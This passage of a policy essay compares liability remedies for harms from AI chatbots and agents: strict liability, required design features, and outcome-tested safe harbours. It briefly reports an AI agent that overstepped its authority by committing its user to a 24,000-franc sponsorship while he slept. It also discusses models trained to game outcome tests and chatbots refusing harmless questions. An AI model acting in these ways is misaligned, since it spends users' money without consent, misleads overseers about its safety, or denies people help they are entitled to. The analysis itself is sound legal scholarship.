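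A company whose policy is exposed as inadequate can end up worse off than if it had no policy. In the employment cases, when the judge examined a policy and found it inadequate, the employee almost always won something. Suppose that in the companion chatbot example, a jury finds the company careless 60% of the time when it recognizes that the paperwork is inadequate, and 40% of the time when there is no paperwork. Paperwork alone then saves the company money only if claimants expose its inadequacy in fewer than about 43% of cases.

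Repeated lawsuits make weak safeguards more likely to be exposed. Lawyers in the coordinated California cases can share documents and experts, so a company cannot rely on each family having to build its case from nothing. Once one jury has learned that a better safeguard was feasible, the next company will struggle to argue that requiring it is unreasonable, much as tug owners could no longer do without radios after *The T.J. Hooper*. Safer medical devices followed litigation, which suggests that this process can work.

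Litigation is less likely to expose hollow safeguards when cases settle early and confidentially, or when the loss is too small to justify paying an expert. Even the federal judges in Krieger's sample usually did not expose weak policies. For every 100 opinions, they deferred to about 40 policies, examined and approved 22, and examined and rejected 20. A chatbot company whose users may die therefore has much more reason to worry about hollow safeguards than a phone company whose customers lose $600.

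### Changing what liability rewards

Strict liability would remove most of the value of proving that a firm took care. If the companion chatbot company had to compensate all ten victims, the paperwork would save it nothing and retraining would save $3 million, even if a jury didn't understand the retraining. The company could still gain from measures that discourage claims or make causation harder to prove. It would also have a stronger reason to refuse useful but risky questions, because it would pay for every injury caused by its answers but not for those caused by its refusals. These effects would be weaker in product cases, where plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect.

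A second approach is to require specific design features. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for AI systems that carry out tasks. The standard would require these systems to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show their uncertainty and sources, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. Courts could treat missing logs as evidence against the company that controlled them.

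In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A confirmation step could have stopped this, and a judge can easily verify whether there was one.

That ease of verification is also the proposal's weakness, because a court that asks only whether a feature exists repeats the mistake of the judges who accepted grievance procedures without examining them. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to clicking through confirmations, that displays of uncertainty may overwhelm them, and that nobody has yet tested whether the proposed features work as intended.

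Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that rules written for a particular technology can lock in early designs and entrench large companies. He prefers general principles such as negligence, which judges can apply to new products. A rule requiring a helpline number in the first reply would illustrate his point, since nearly every chatbot in Nepal's study already gives one and the remaining problems come in later replies. But general principles do not solve the problem of visibility, because the judges in the employment cases were also applying a broad legal standard to policies.

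The third approach ties liability to measured outcomes. For example, a safe harbour could cover companies whose chatbots mishandle no more than 2% of crisis conversations in an independent laboratory's test. The test would have to include follow-up messages and cover every new version. It would also have to limit how often a chatbot can refuse harmless questions, or a company could pass by having it refuse everything. About 3,000 varied conversations would be enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within half a percentage point.

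Companies will train their models to pass outcome tests, so the laboratory would have to keep the test conversations secret and replace them regularly. Experts must also agree on what counts as a failure, and they do not yet agree on how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. The tests measure what a chatbot writes, which may not predict whether people get hurt. Publishing reports of actual injuries, as the FDA does for medical devices, would help researchers check whether it does.

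| Remedy | What it rewards | How a company could get around it | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Fewer compensated injuries | Discourage claims or keep few assets | Probably more |
| Required design features | Features that an inspector can find | Install them in a form that users ignore | Depends on the feature |
| Liability tied to outcomes | Better results on independent tests | Train for the test | Fewer, if the test counts them |

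The best remedy depends on the harm. Strict liability suits the phone company's false "yes", because the company wrote the terms, and a customer who gets a refusal can call the company instead. A confirmation step suits an agent that can spend money or cancel a contract, since a single click can prevent a loss that is hard to undo. Crisis conversations are the best candidates for outcome tests, because a required message covers only the first reply and strict liability could push companies to stop talking to the people who most need an answer.
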